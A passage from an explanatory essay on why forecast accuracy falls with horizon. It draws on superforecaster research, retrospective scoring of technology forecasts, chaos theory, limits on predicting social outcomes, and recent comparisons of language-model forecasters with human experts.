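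A track record predicts future accuracy well because it reflects everything that stays the same about a forecaster, including how much they read and how often they check the news. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted accuracy better than their estimated skill did until about 40 questions had resolved. The paid workers all had to make at least five forecasts per session, so they differed less in effort, and for them estimated skill was the best predictor among the performance measures from the start. Stable differences in accuracy therefore show that forecasting skill exists, but not that it consists of mental capacity.

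### Bias, information and noise

Correlations show who forecasts well but not what the others do wrong. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues introduced the BIN model, which splits forecast error into the three parts named in the title, and applied it to the Good Judgment Project.

A simple example shows what each part means. Suppose the available evidence supports an 80 per cent probability for half of the questions and 20 per cent for the other half. A forecaster who uses the evidence perfectly gives exactly those probabilities, and the formula 2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)² gives an expected Brier score of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Other forecasters can fall short in three ways:

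| Forecaster | Forecasts where evidence supports 80% | Forecasts where evidence supports 20% | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the evidence perfectly | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Biased | 90% | 30% | 0.34 |
| Noisy | 70% or 90% at random | 10% or 30% at random | 0.34 |
| No useful information | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Bias is a consistent lean towards saying that events will happen, or that they won't. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to what happens. Information is the part of a forecast that varies with the outcome. In this example, bias and noise reduce accuracy by the same amount, but they affect the forecasts differently. The biased forecaster's average forecast is 60 per cent, although only half of the events happen. The noisy forecaster has the correct average but gives different answers to similar questions. The uninformed forecaster assigns no higher a probability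 to events that happen than to events that don't.

In practice, nobody knows what the evidence supports, so Satopää's team had to infer the three parts from many forecasts and outcomes. Their model assumes that each event happens if a hidden quantity is above zero. Each forecaster receives a signal about that quantity and turns it into a probability. Bias is an average shift in the signal, information is the signal's covariance with the hidden quantity (how much the two move together), and noise is the variance in the signal that is unrelated to that quantity. The team estimated these values for two groups at a time, for example people with and without training. They then calculated how much the better group's advantage would change if the groups differed in only one of the three.

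The Good Judgment Project improved accuracy in three ways: training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, and selecting the best of them as superforecasters. In the BIN analysis, all three worked mainly by reducing noise. Teamwork and selection also helped people get more information out of the evidence. The result for training was unexpected because the training was designed to correct psychological biases. But a psychological bias can produce noise in this model. If wishful thinking makes one person's forecast too high and another's too low, the errors don't consistently push forecasts in one direction.

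The effect of training is the best evidence that some of the error comes from poor practice rather than limited capacity. In a study that Kokotajlo quotes, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over the control group. An hour of instruction can't enlarge someone's working memory or raise their IQ. The training taught methods, such as averaging several estimates and starting from how often an event had happened in a comparison class of similar cases. When trained forecasters recorded which methods they had used, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Kokotajlo suspects that this is partly because questions with a good comparison class are easier.

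Averaging many people's forecasts also reduces noise without making anyone more capable. In the example above, a noisy forecaster's random error of 10 points adds a penalty of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. If 10 such forecasters make independent errors, the variance of their average is a tenth as large, so the penalty falls to 0.002. If 10 forecasters share the same bias, averaging does not reduce it.

Some noise is visible even before the events happen. A person who gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of not winning has made an error whatever the result, because the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply such rules. They cite evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate.

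However, some noise may not be correctable. Noise is a statistical category, and limited capacity may cause some of it. A forecaster who loses track of an intermediate result will give a different answer on another day, which would count as noise. Training and averaging can remove some noise, but their success doesn't establish how much would remain after the best possible practice. The model's "information" part is also ambiguous, because it doesn't separate people who missed the news from people who didn't see how it was relevant to the question.

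### How finely people can tell probabilities apart

People might also be unable to distinguish between similar degrees of uncertainty. If a forecaster can't tell a 63 per cent chance from a 67 per cent chance, the second digit is meaningless, and rounding both numbers shouldn't make the forecasts less accurate on average. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by rounding 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to coarser steps and scoring them again.

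Rounding a single forecast reduces its accuracy very little. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 63 per cent chance and someone rounds it to 60 per cent, the expected Brier score rises by 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points never raises the expected score by more than 0.005. Detecting an effect this small would take a very large number of forecasts.

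Friedman's team found that accuracy consistently fell when they replaced numerical forecasts with categories as coarse as common verbal expressions, including the phrases recommended to US intelligence analysts. The result held under different scoring rules and did not depend on very short horizons or on forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent. The best forecasters could make even finer distinctions. Kokotajlo first reported that superforecasters lost accuracy when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points, but later said the correct figure may be 10.

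Even on the more cautious figure, superforecasters used more than 11 levels of probability, which is finer than rounding to the nearest 10 per cent. Miller's participants could sort tones into only five to nine categories. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Miller's participants had to judge each tone by ear, whereas a forecaster can count past cases and calculate. If 12 of 19 similar governments fell within a year, the forecaster can write down 63 per cent without feeling any difference between that and 60. The precision comes partly from arithmetic, so this is another case of a method extending what people can do unaided.

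### What people have in common

On this evidence, many forecasters are much less accurate than people can be. They would improve if they used base rates, revised their forecasts and averaged them with other people's. Differences in ability also matter, more in the general population than among tournament volunteers, but the evidence does not suggest that raw intelligence usually limits volunteers' accuracy.

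Comparing forecasters can't reveal a limit they all share. If a question were too hard for even the most able forecasters, as the five-way problems were for Halford's participants, ability would barely correlate with accuracy on it, as would also happen if the event were unpredictable. The BIN model has the same weakness because it can measure only information that some forecaster used.

Mellers's analysis covered only short-term questions. None stayed open for much more than a year, and a typical one closed within four months. Most of the people and institutions that will decide the answer to such a question are already in place, and the news usually covers them. The Good Judgment Project's questions also came with a fixed list of possible answers. Someone forecasting a new technology decades ahead may have no such list and much less evidence to go on, so removing noise could still leave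 most of the error.

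## How far ahead technology has been forecast, and why accuracy falls

Most forecasts that reach further than the Good Judgment Project's come from books and official reports whose writers did not expect anyone to score them. Years later, researchers have had to decide what each forecast meant and look up what happened. The resulting scores are rough, but there is little other direct evidence of how well people foresee technology ten to thirty years ahead.

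### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list against what happened. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What?", short for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-highest rating. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, about 45 of the hundred met this standard. The highest-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use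 of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest rated.

Albright reported that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50 per cent. He attributed this to the steady trends that computing already had in 1967. Falling costs and rising capability made new uses possible, which brought in more people to keep the trends going.

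Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45 of their hundred innovations to arrive, though 45 might be respectable for a list that included hibernation. They wrote that responsible opinion could be found to rate each item very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considered milder readings of this sentence, but thought it most likely that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, because the book also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them chances of up to 83 per cent.

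If Kahn and Wiener had put 90 per cent on every item in the first list, their average Brier score (from 0 to 2, lower is better) would have been 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.55 × 1.62 = 0.90. Putting 50 per cent on all hundred items, which takes no knowledge of technology, would have scored 0.50. Most of the difference comes from overconfidence, which they could have reduced without predicting the technology any better.

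### Success rates at different horizons

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only two, method and horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons and those that used quantitative methods were more accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

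Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then examined longer horizons for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) took 761 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Her team could verify 435 of them, on subjects from population to spacecraft. The success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond 20, so it did not fall overall as the horizon lengthened.

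Although the success rate is constant, thirty-year forecasts are probably less accurate about the year than ten-year ones. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, Mullins counted it as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could therefore be three years out, and a thirty-year forecast nine. If a third of forecasts succeed at both horizons, the typical error in years is probably about three times as large at the longer one. This suggests that timing errors grow roughly in proportion to the horizon.

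Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and expert forecasts 16 per cent. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one study, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so Mullins could not tell how much of their low success rate was due to the method and how much to that study. Results also varied widely between studies that used the same method. Among those that used quantitative trends, NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 forecasts right and a United Nations study of agriculture got 2 of 10.

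Fye and Mullins both found that predicted events were as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it. If exponential growth bias dominated long-range forecasts, the dates predicted for growing technologies would usually have been too late. The bias may still have affected some forecasts and been roughly cancelled out by errors in the other direction, such as those caused by enthusiasm for a favourite project.

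Success rates differ considerably between collections of forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, obtained an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. That figure is an average of expert ratings, so it is not directly comparable with Wise's share of predictions that came true. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that technology becomes unforeseeable after a decade or two. Armies replace their equipment slowly, which may have made these forecasts easier.

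Wise also found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. For transformative change, the effects matter most. A forecaster in 1900 who correctly expected millions of cars would still have had to work out how they would change cities.

### Vague wording and selection

The 1964 RAND study forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. This might have meant one vaccine against everything, or the wide use of many vaccines, which already existed. The study also predicted a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misreading such forecasts, but they still had to mark them right or wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites another 1964 forecast,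 of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess program that could beat any human would count.

Someone who scores an ambiguous forecast decades later knows what happened and can easily choose the reading that matches. A strict scorer may instead fail a forecast that was right in substance. Albright's panel disagreed most about ambiguous items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

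Even a precisely worded forecast can be impossible to check, because the statistics or the country it refers to may no longer exist by the time it falls due. Mullins's documents included forecasts for Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. Her team left 43 per cent of the assessable forecasts unverified because they ran out of time or could not establish with enough confidence what had happened. If all of these had failed, the overall success rate would have been 20 per cent instead of 35, and if all had come true, it would have been 63.

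Forecasters also choose their own subjects, and those writing about a date thirty years off may prefer slow-moving quantities such as population, where most of the people concerned have already been born. Nearly a third of the forecasts Mullins verified were demographic, and 41 per cent of the demographic forecasts succeeded, compared with 18 per cent of the economic ones. If the longest-range forecasts tended to be about the slowest-changing subjects, the overall success rate could stay flat as the range grew even if accuracy on each subject fell steeply.

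It is also unclear how hard the forecasts were, because nobody asked ordinary newspaper readers in 1967 to judge Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for comparison. And because the panel rated only what was on the list, a forecaster could get every item right and still miss the technology that changed people's lives most.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

A better test would ask the same people the same precise questions at several horizons. Philip Tetlock did this with political experts long before the Good Judgment Project. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of a country's budget. Random guessing among three answers is right a third of the time, which gave him the baseline that studies of technology forecasts usually lack. When he published the results in 2005, few forecasts beyond five years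 had fallen due. Open Philanthropy points out that expert accuracy only moved towards chance, and by less than people suggest when they cite the results, as they often do, as showing that it drops to chance at five years.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, which rarely happen in any one year. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on subjects where expertise had not helped with shorter-range forecasts.

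The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had drawn a harsher conclusion from Tetlock's earlier work. They argued in 2009 that the problem lay in the environment and that the task was "simply impossible", because his experts did no better than careful newspaper readers on long-term questions. If the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, they argued, the twentieth century would surely have been different, but nobody could say how. The later result on nuclear weapons is some evidence against their conclusion, at least for slow processes. Their inference was already doubtful, because experts and newspaper readers could have shared the same cognitive limit.

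### Forecasts of artificial intelligence

Predictions about artificial intelligence were once notorious for being wrong. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would pass for a person in conversation 30 per cent of the time. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions, made since the 1950s, of when machines would match human thinking. Expert predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts and past predictions that had already failed. In every decade, the most common prediction was that machines would reach this level in 15 to 25 years. The data did not support a popular joke that people predict it will happen just before their own deaths.

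This pattern suggests that the predictions came more from habit than from calculation, but it can't show that the latest ones were wrong. A 2012 prediction of "15 to 25 years" meant 2027 to 2037.

More recent forecasts with shorter horizons have mostly underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asked superforecasters and subject experts when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent, according to the institute's 2025 review of the results. Both groups also gave AI systems a less than even chance of reaching the scores they had achieved by mid-2025 on three standard tests, and the superforecasters again gave the lower odds.

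These errors all concern one underlying trend, so four surprises are barely stronger evidence than one. But the experts forecast better than the superforecasters, although both groups could read the same public research. Some of the superforecasters' error therefore came from what they knew or how they used it, rather than from the trend being unpredictable.

The institute later asked a panel of experts to forecast the longest task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median was 3 hours 24 minutes. An AI system reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, with more than seven months left. Progress would have to nearly stop for the median to turn out too high. A good median is too low half the time, so this case alone is weak evidence, but it continues the pattern of the tournament.

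Forecasts of when AI will do most human work can't yet be scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some errors can still be found in advance. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap between the two dates may be reasonable, since a machine could be capable of a job long before an employer uses it. But Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The unpredictability of the world can't explain that shift,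 because the event being forecast is the same.

### Weather, chaos and the predictability ceiling

Even a perfect forecaster would lose accuracy as the horizon grew, and weather is the clearest case. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until the forecast for a particular place is useless. Meteorologists have estimated that detailed local forecasts are impossible more than 15 or 16 days ahead, however much data they collect. This estimated limit is stricter than the predictability ceiling, which is based only on the information available at the time of the forecast.

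The computer scientist Curry Guinn uses a very simple equation to explain the effect in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020). An object's position, x, changes once a second. The new value is the square of the old one minus 1.9:

x(t) = x(t − 1)² − 1.9.

If x starts at 0.5, it moves to −1.65, then to 0.82, and keeps swinging back and forth without ever repeating, though nothing about the motion is random. If an observer's first measurement is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, the predicted path matches the real one for about 44 seconds and then diverges completely. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to the starting point "chaos".

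Guinn counted how long a prediction stayed within 50 per cent of the true value. With the error of a ten-billionth of a metre, the horizon was 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times more precise, it was 74 seconds. The reason for such a small gain is that the error grows by multiplication:

1. Suppose an initial error e grows on average by a factor g each second. After T seconds it is e × g^T.
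2. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size D, which happens after T = ln(D/e)/ln(g) seconds.
3. A measurement k times more precise replaces e with e/k, which adds ln(k)/ln(g) seconds to the horizon.

In Guinn's example, a k of one million adds 25 seconds, so g is about 1.74 and each tenfold gain in precision adds about four seconds. He calculated that even measuring down to the Planck length, which he takes to be the smallest measurable distance, would extend the horizon to only about three times its original length.

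Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Guinn notes that x always stays between −2 and 2, and an observer can find that out with a very crude measurement. Similarly, everyone knows that Paris will be warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Much of what people want to know about technology is more like the comparison between seasons than the forecast for a single day.

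### How predictable social outcomes are

No equation describes the spread of an invention, so researchers estimate from data how accurately social events can be predicted. One approach is to collect as much information as possible, apply the best available methods and see how much of the variation remains unexplained. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) did this for Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They predicted how many times users would share a post, using detailed data about its content, its author and how widely the author's earlier posts had spread. Their best models explained less than half of the variance.

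They also simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network that resembled Twitter, where they knew everything, including how infectious each post was. When they ran the same post many times, it sometimes spread widely and sometimes died out, depending on who happened to see it early. Predictions could be more accurate than on the real Twitter, but only if all posts were much alike and the forecaster knew their quality exactly. A little uncertainty about quality reduced accuracy sharply, to a level close to that of the models used on real Twitter data. New products also spread partly by people copying one another, so a similar limit may apply to predicting the success of a particular gadget. It should apply less to a whole class of technology, because if one company's product fails through bad luck, another's may succeed.

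The Fragile Families Challenge comes close to the ideal test, which would hold the information fixed and vary the forecaster's power. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams the same data on several thousand American families. The data included nearly 13,000 variables, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could use any method, and many used machine learning.

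The best predictions explained about 20 per cent of the variance in school grades and in the family's material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20 per cent makes the typical error only about 11 per cent smaller than predicting the average for every child would, because √0.8 is 0.89. A simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

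This is good evidence that more elaborate calculation would not have improved predictions much with these data. But the limit may come more from the data than from how unpredictable families are. A questionnaire given when a child is nine can't record a parent's illness when the child is twelve, and a few thousand families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables interact. A forecaster with other information, such as a teacher who sees the child every day, might do better. Like any comparison between forecasters, the challenge also could not reveal a weakness that all 160 teams shared.

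### Whether more intelligence would extend foresight

Guinn's equation implies that knowledge must grow exponentially to extend the forecast horizon by equal steps. He concludes that machines with vastly more computing power may be only marginally better than people at prediction and planning, which he considers the main purpose of intelligence. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a similar argument in 2016. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes him as writing that there is normally a point ahead at which "things become too misty to compute any more", and that extra computing power doesn't help there because uncertainty dominates.

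Guinn's second argument, for events that are not chaotic, is that the number of possible futures multiplies with every step ahead. He tested it with the chess program Stockfish in 100 middlegame positions. Searching more positions at first led the program to choose one of the best three moves more often, but searching about a billion was no better than searching 8 million. However, the "best" moves were those that Stockfish itself chose after a four-hour search, so the experiment couldn't detect any mistake that the program makes at every depth. Guinn mentions that another program, AlphaZero, beat Stockfish decisively, which suggests that a program could still gain a good deal by judging positions better instead of searching further.

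Kaj Sotala, who worked with Armstrong on the AI predictions, accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence is that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than others did. He argues that people should not differ this much if every small gain required exponentially more effort.

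Sotala also draws on Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, a limit that Klein thought might come from working memory. In one of Klein's examples, a professor predicted the course of Poland's move to a market economy fairly well by considering inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate together. Less expert people named only the first two and did not simulate anything. The professor still expected unemployment to rise too quickly, because he did not foresee that the government would hesitate to close unproductive factories. Sotala notes that the next model could include the government's caution as a further cause, and argues that an AI with large, explicit simulations could keep correcting them from such feedback. However, this feedback is available only after a forecast has failed.

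The limits of prediction also rise as knowledge improves. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists learned which measurements mattered. Forecasts improved even though meteorologists' brains had not changed. An estimate of the limit based on the best forecasts of 1850 would have been far too low, and the limits estimated from the Twitter and family studies could be too low for the same reason.

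Much of the dispute depends on how large errors are at the start and how fast they grow. Guinn's observer starts with an extremely precise measurement, which makes the extra 25 seconds look small. By the same arithmetic, an observer who could measure only to the nearest centimetre could predict about 16 seconds ahead, and a million-fold improvement in precision would more than double that, to about 41 seconds. People's knowledge of the causes of technological change is surely much closer in precision to a measurement to the nearest centimetre than to one to the nearest ten-billionth of a metre.

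Errors also may not grow exponentially. In the formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on technology costs, uncertainty grows at most in proportion to the horizon. A forecaster who could foresee enough of the coming shocks to halve their unforeseen part could forecast more than twice as far ahead with the same accuracy. Better understanding therefore extends foresight much further under this formula than under Guinn's equation. The spread of a single product through copying may be closer to chaos, while the cost of a whole technology seems closer to Farmer and Lafond's formula.

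The superforecasters' advantage also doesn't show how much greater ability would extend a forecaster's horizon, partly because the advantage came from more than ability. Another reason is that the comparison between 100 and 300 days is a single observation that fits two very different rules. If extra skill triples any horizon, a person who can see ten years ahead would see thirty, but if it adds 200 days, the same person would gain little more than half a year. Researchers would need to compare the same two groups at much longer horizons to tell these rules apart.

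### Reading a falling accuracy curve

Suppose two battery designs compete, and each year the leader has a 10 per cent chance of losing first place to the other. A forecaster knows today's leader and the yearly chance of a change. The probability that today's leader will also be ahead in t years, even if it loses the lead and regains it in between, is (1 + 0.8^t)/2, which is 90 per cent after one year but only 55 per cent after ten. The table shows the expected Brier score of a forecaster who states these probabilities exactly, and of one who says 90 per cent at every horizon.

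| Years ahead | States the exact probability | Always says 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

The first forecaster makes no mistakes, yet their accuracy still falls to that of a coin toss, so the entire decline is due to the world rather than the forecaster. The second forecaster's accuracy falls faster, and only the difference between the two is due to human error. Even this difference doesn't reflect a cognitive limit, because a little arithmetic would remove it.

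In practice, researchers see only something like the second column. A falling curve is therefore not evidence of a limit in the brain unless they also know how fast the ceiling falls. They can work this out for weather because they have equations for the atmosphere and can calculate how errors grow in them, but nobody has such a theory for technology.

Researchers can look for a better forecaster with the same information. If a formula predicts more accurately than the experts ten years ahead, as it did for most of the energy technologies in Meng's comparison, at least that much of the experts' error was avoidable. Researchers can't set a maximum, because a still better method might turn up later.

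The gap between strong and weak forecasters at different horizons can also help explain why accuracy falls. If more distant questions require longer chains of reasoning, less able people should fall behind first, and the gap should widen. If the gap closes, either the events have become too unpredictable for skill to help or the task has become too hard even for the best forecasters. Tetlock's specialists kept an advantage on nuclear weapons for as long as 25 years, so neither had fully happened on that subject. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for technology. People who make twenty-year forecasts also get only a few chances in a career to learn from the results, so some of the decline at long range may simply reflect a lack of practice.

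## What happens when machines do the forecasting

Researchers can test whether human forecasters fall short of the predictability ceiling by giving a machine and a group of people the same questions and information. If the machine forecasts clearly better, the people's extra error was avoidable. If both level off at the same accuracy, insufficient information or unpredictable events are the more likely explanation. This second inference is weaker because the machine may make the same mistakes as the people.

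Formulas have already beaten experts at forecasting energy costs, but they need a long numerical record, which doesn't exist for most questions about technology. Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can work from the same written question and news reports as a person.

### How a language model produces a forecast

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes the instructions that its own bots follow on yes-or-no questions. A forecast goes through these steps:

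1. A news service finds relevant articles. The bot's program adds a summary of them to the question, its background and the exact rules for deciding the answer.
2. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could be yes. The instructions tell it to give extra weight to the status quo. It then gives a probability.
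3. The program repeats the forecast (five times for Metaculus's bots) and combines the answers.
4. Some developers then recalibrate the result, using the bot's past forecasts to correct a tendency to be too cautious or too confident.

Platt scaling, a common method of recalibration, adjusts the logarithm of a forecast's odds. The new value is a + b × the old one, where a and b are the numbers that would have made past forecasts most accurate. If a bot has been too cautious, b is above 1. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes 78 per cent, while one of 50 per cent does not change. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, reports that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

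The steps deal with the three kinds of error in the BIN model. Searching adds information, repetition reduces noise, and recalibration can remove a consistent bias. Information seems to matter a great deal. In a live test cited in the review, one system's Brier score was 3.6 times as large without search.

More elaborate systems divide the question into parts and send several copies of a model to investigate them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one such system, built by FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites in two minutes, and after five it gave a 7 per cent chance. It reasoned that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that little time remained for clinical trials, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. A machine can evidently produce a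 reasoned long-range forecast in minutes, but nobody can score this one until 2040.

### Why the questions must come after the training data

A model trained on text from 2025 may have learned who won an election in 2024, so a question about that election tests recall rather than forecasting. Instructing the model to answer as if the result were unknown doesn't solve the problem. One study in the Metaculus review found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when researchers tried this. Searches can also reveal the answer, because search engines sometimes put the wrong date on an article.

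Even a small leak of answers can decide a close comparison. Phan and colleagues tested a model on 177 past questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. A model no better than the crowd could have produced this gap if it already knew the answers to three or four questions of typical difficulty. According to the review, the result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

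The safest method is to record forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. But researchers studying long-range foresight then have to wait the full length of the forecast horizon for their results.

### Predicting which products would raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested how well language models and people could predict which new technology products would raise the most money. They chose 30 American projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pay towards a product before it exists. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. The models and people made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still open.

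Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which described the product, team and risks but left out the product's name and the money raised so far. Each model compared every project with every other, once in each order, which made 870 comparisons. Each time, it wrote an analysis and then chose a winner. A project's number of wins determined its predicted rank.

The researchers compared the models with two groups of people. The first was 346 managers recruited online, who each judged three pairs and together covered all 870. The second was three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without using any technology.

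The table shows the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means it was unrelated to the actual order. The last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects with the money raised by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Top-five money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
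| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Gemini's lead over the managers in rank correlation is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since a gap this large would appear about 6 per cent of the time if the two were equally good (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of about twenty models, and nobody knew beforehand which would win. But most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky model.

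The managers look much better in the last column. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and a few accounted for most of the money. The managers put those few near the top, and most of their mistakes were in ranking the mediocre projects. Someone who only wanted to pick the big winners would have done about as well with the managers as with the best models.

The test gave every forecaster the same summaries but could not equalise what they already knew. A model's training data covers far more past products than any manager has read about, so part of its advantage may come from stored information. Csaszar and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning also mattered. Across 19 models, scores on a test of expert-level reasoning accounted for 32 per cent of the variance in forecasting performance, compared with 4 per cent for scores on a test of broad academic knowledge. However, the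 models came from a handful of families, so they do not amount to 19 independent cases.

The tournament is good evidence that ordinary managers forecast less accurately than was possible on this task, and weaker evidence that skilled investors did. It concerned only whether people would pay for a product within a few weeks, and a project can raise half a million dollars for a device that never works.

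### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a much wider range of subjects. It generates half of its questions automatically from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts, and takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model.

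By July 2026 that gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were too, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On the questions from markets and platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. These results don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, since a test can easily miss a modest difference.

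The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions that the newer systems answered. It admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, raised further objections. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the outcome. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although much of their accuracy comes from teamwork and updating. The company also pointed to an earlier finding that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. If a model copies market prices, its score is little evidence of its own forecasting ability. Nobody has established how far the leading systems rely on such copying.

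The comparison can favour people by setting a single model against the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, since a median removes much of the noise in individual forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised this objection.

### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by having people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. One team is made up of ten of its professional forecasters, known as Pros, and the other of the ten best bots, which cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Typical questions from spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

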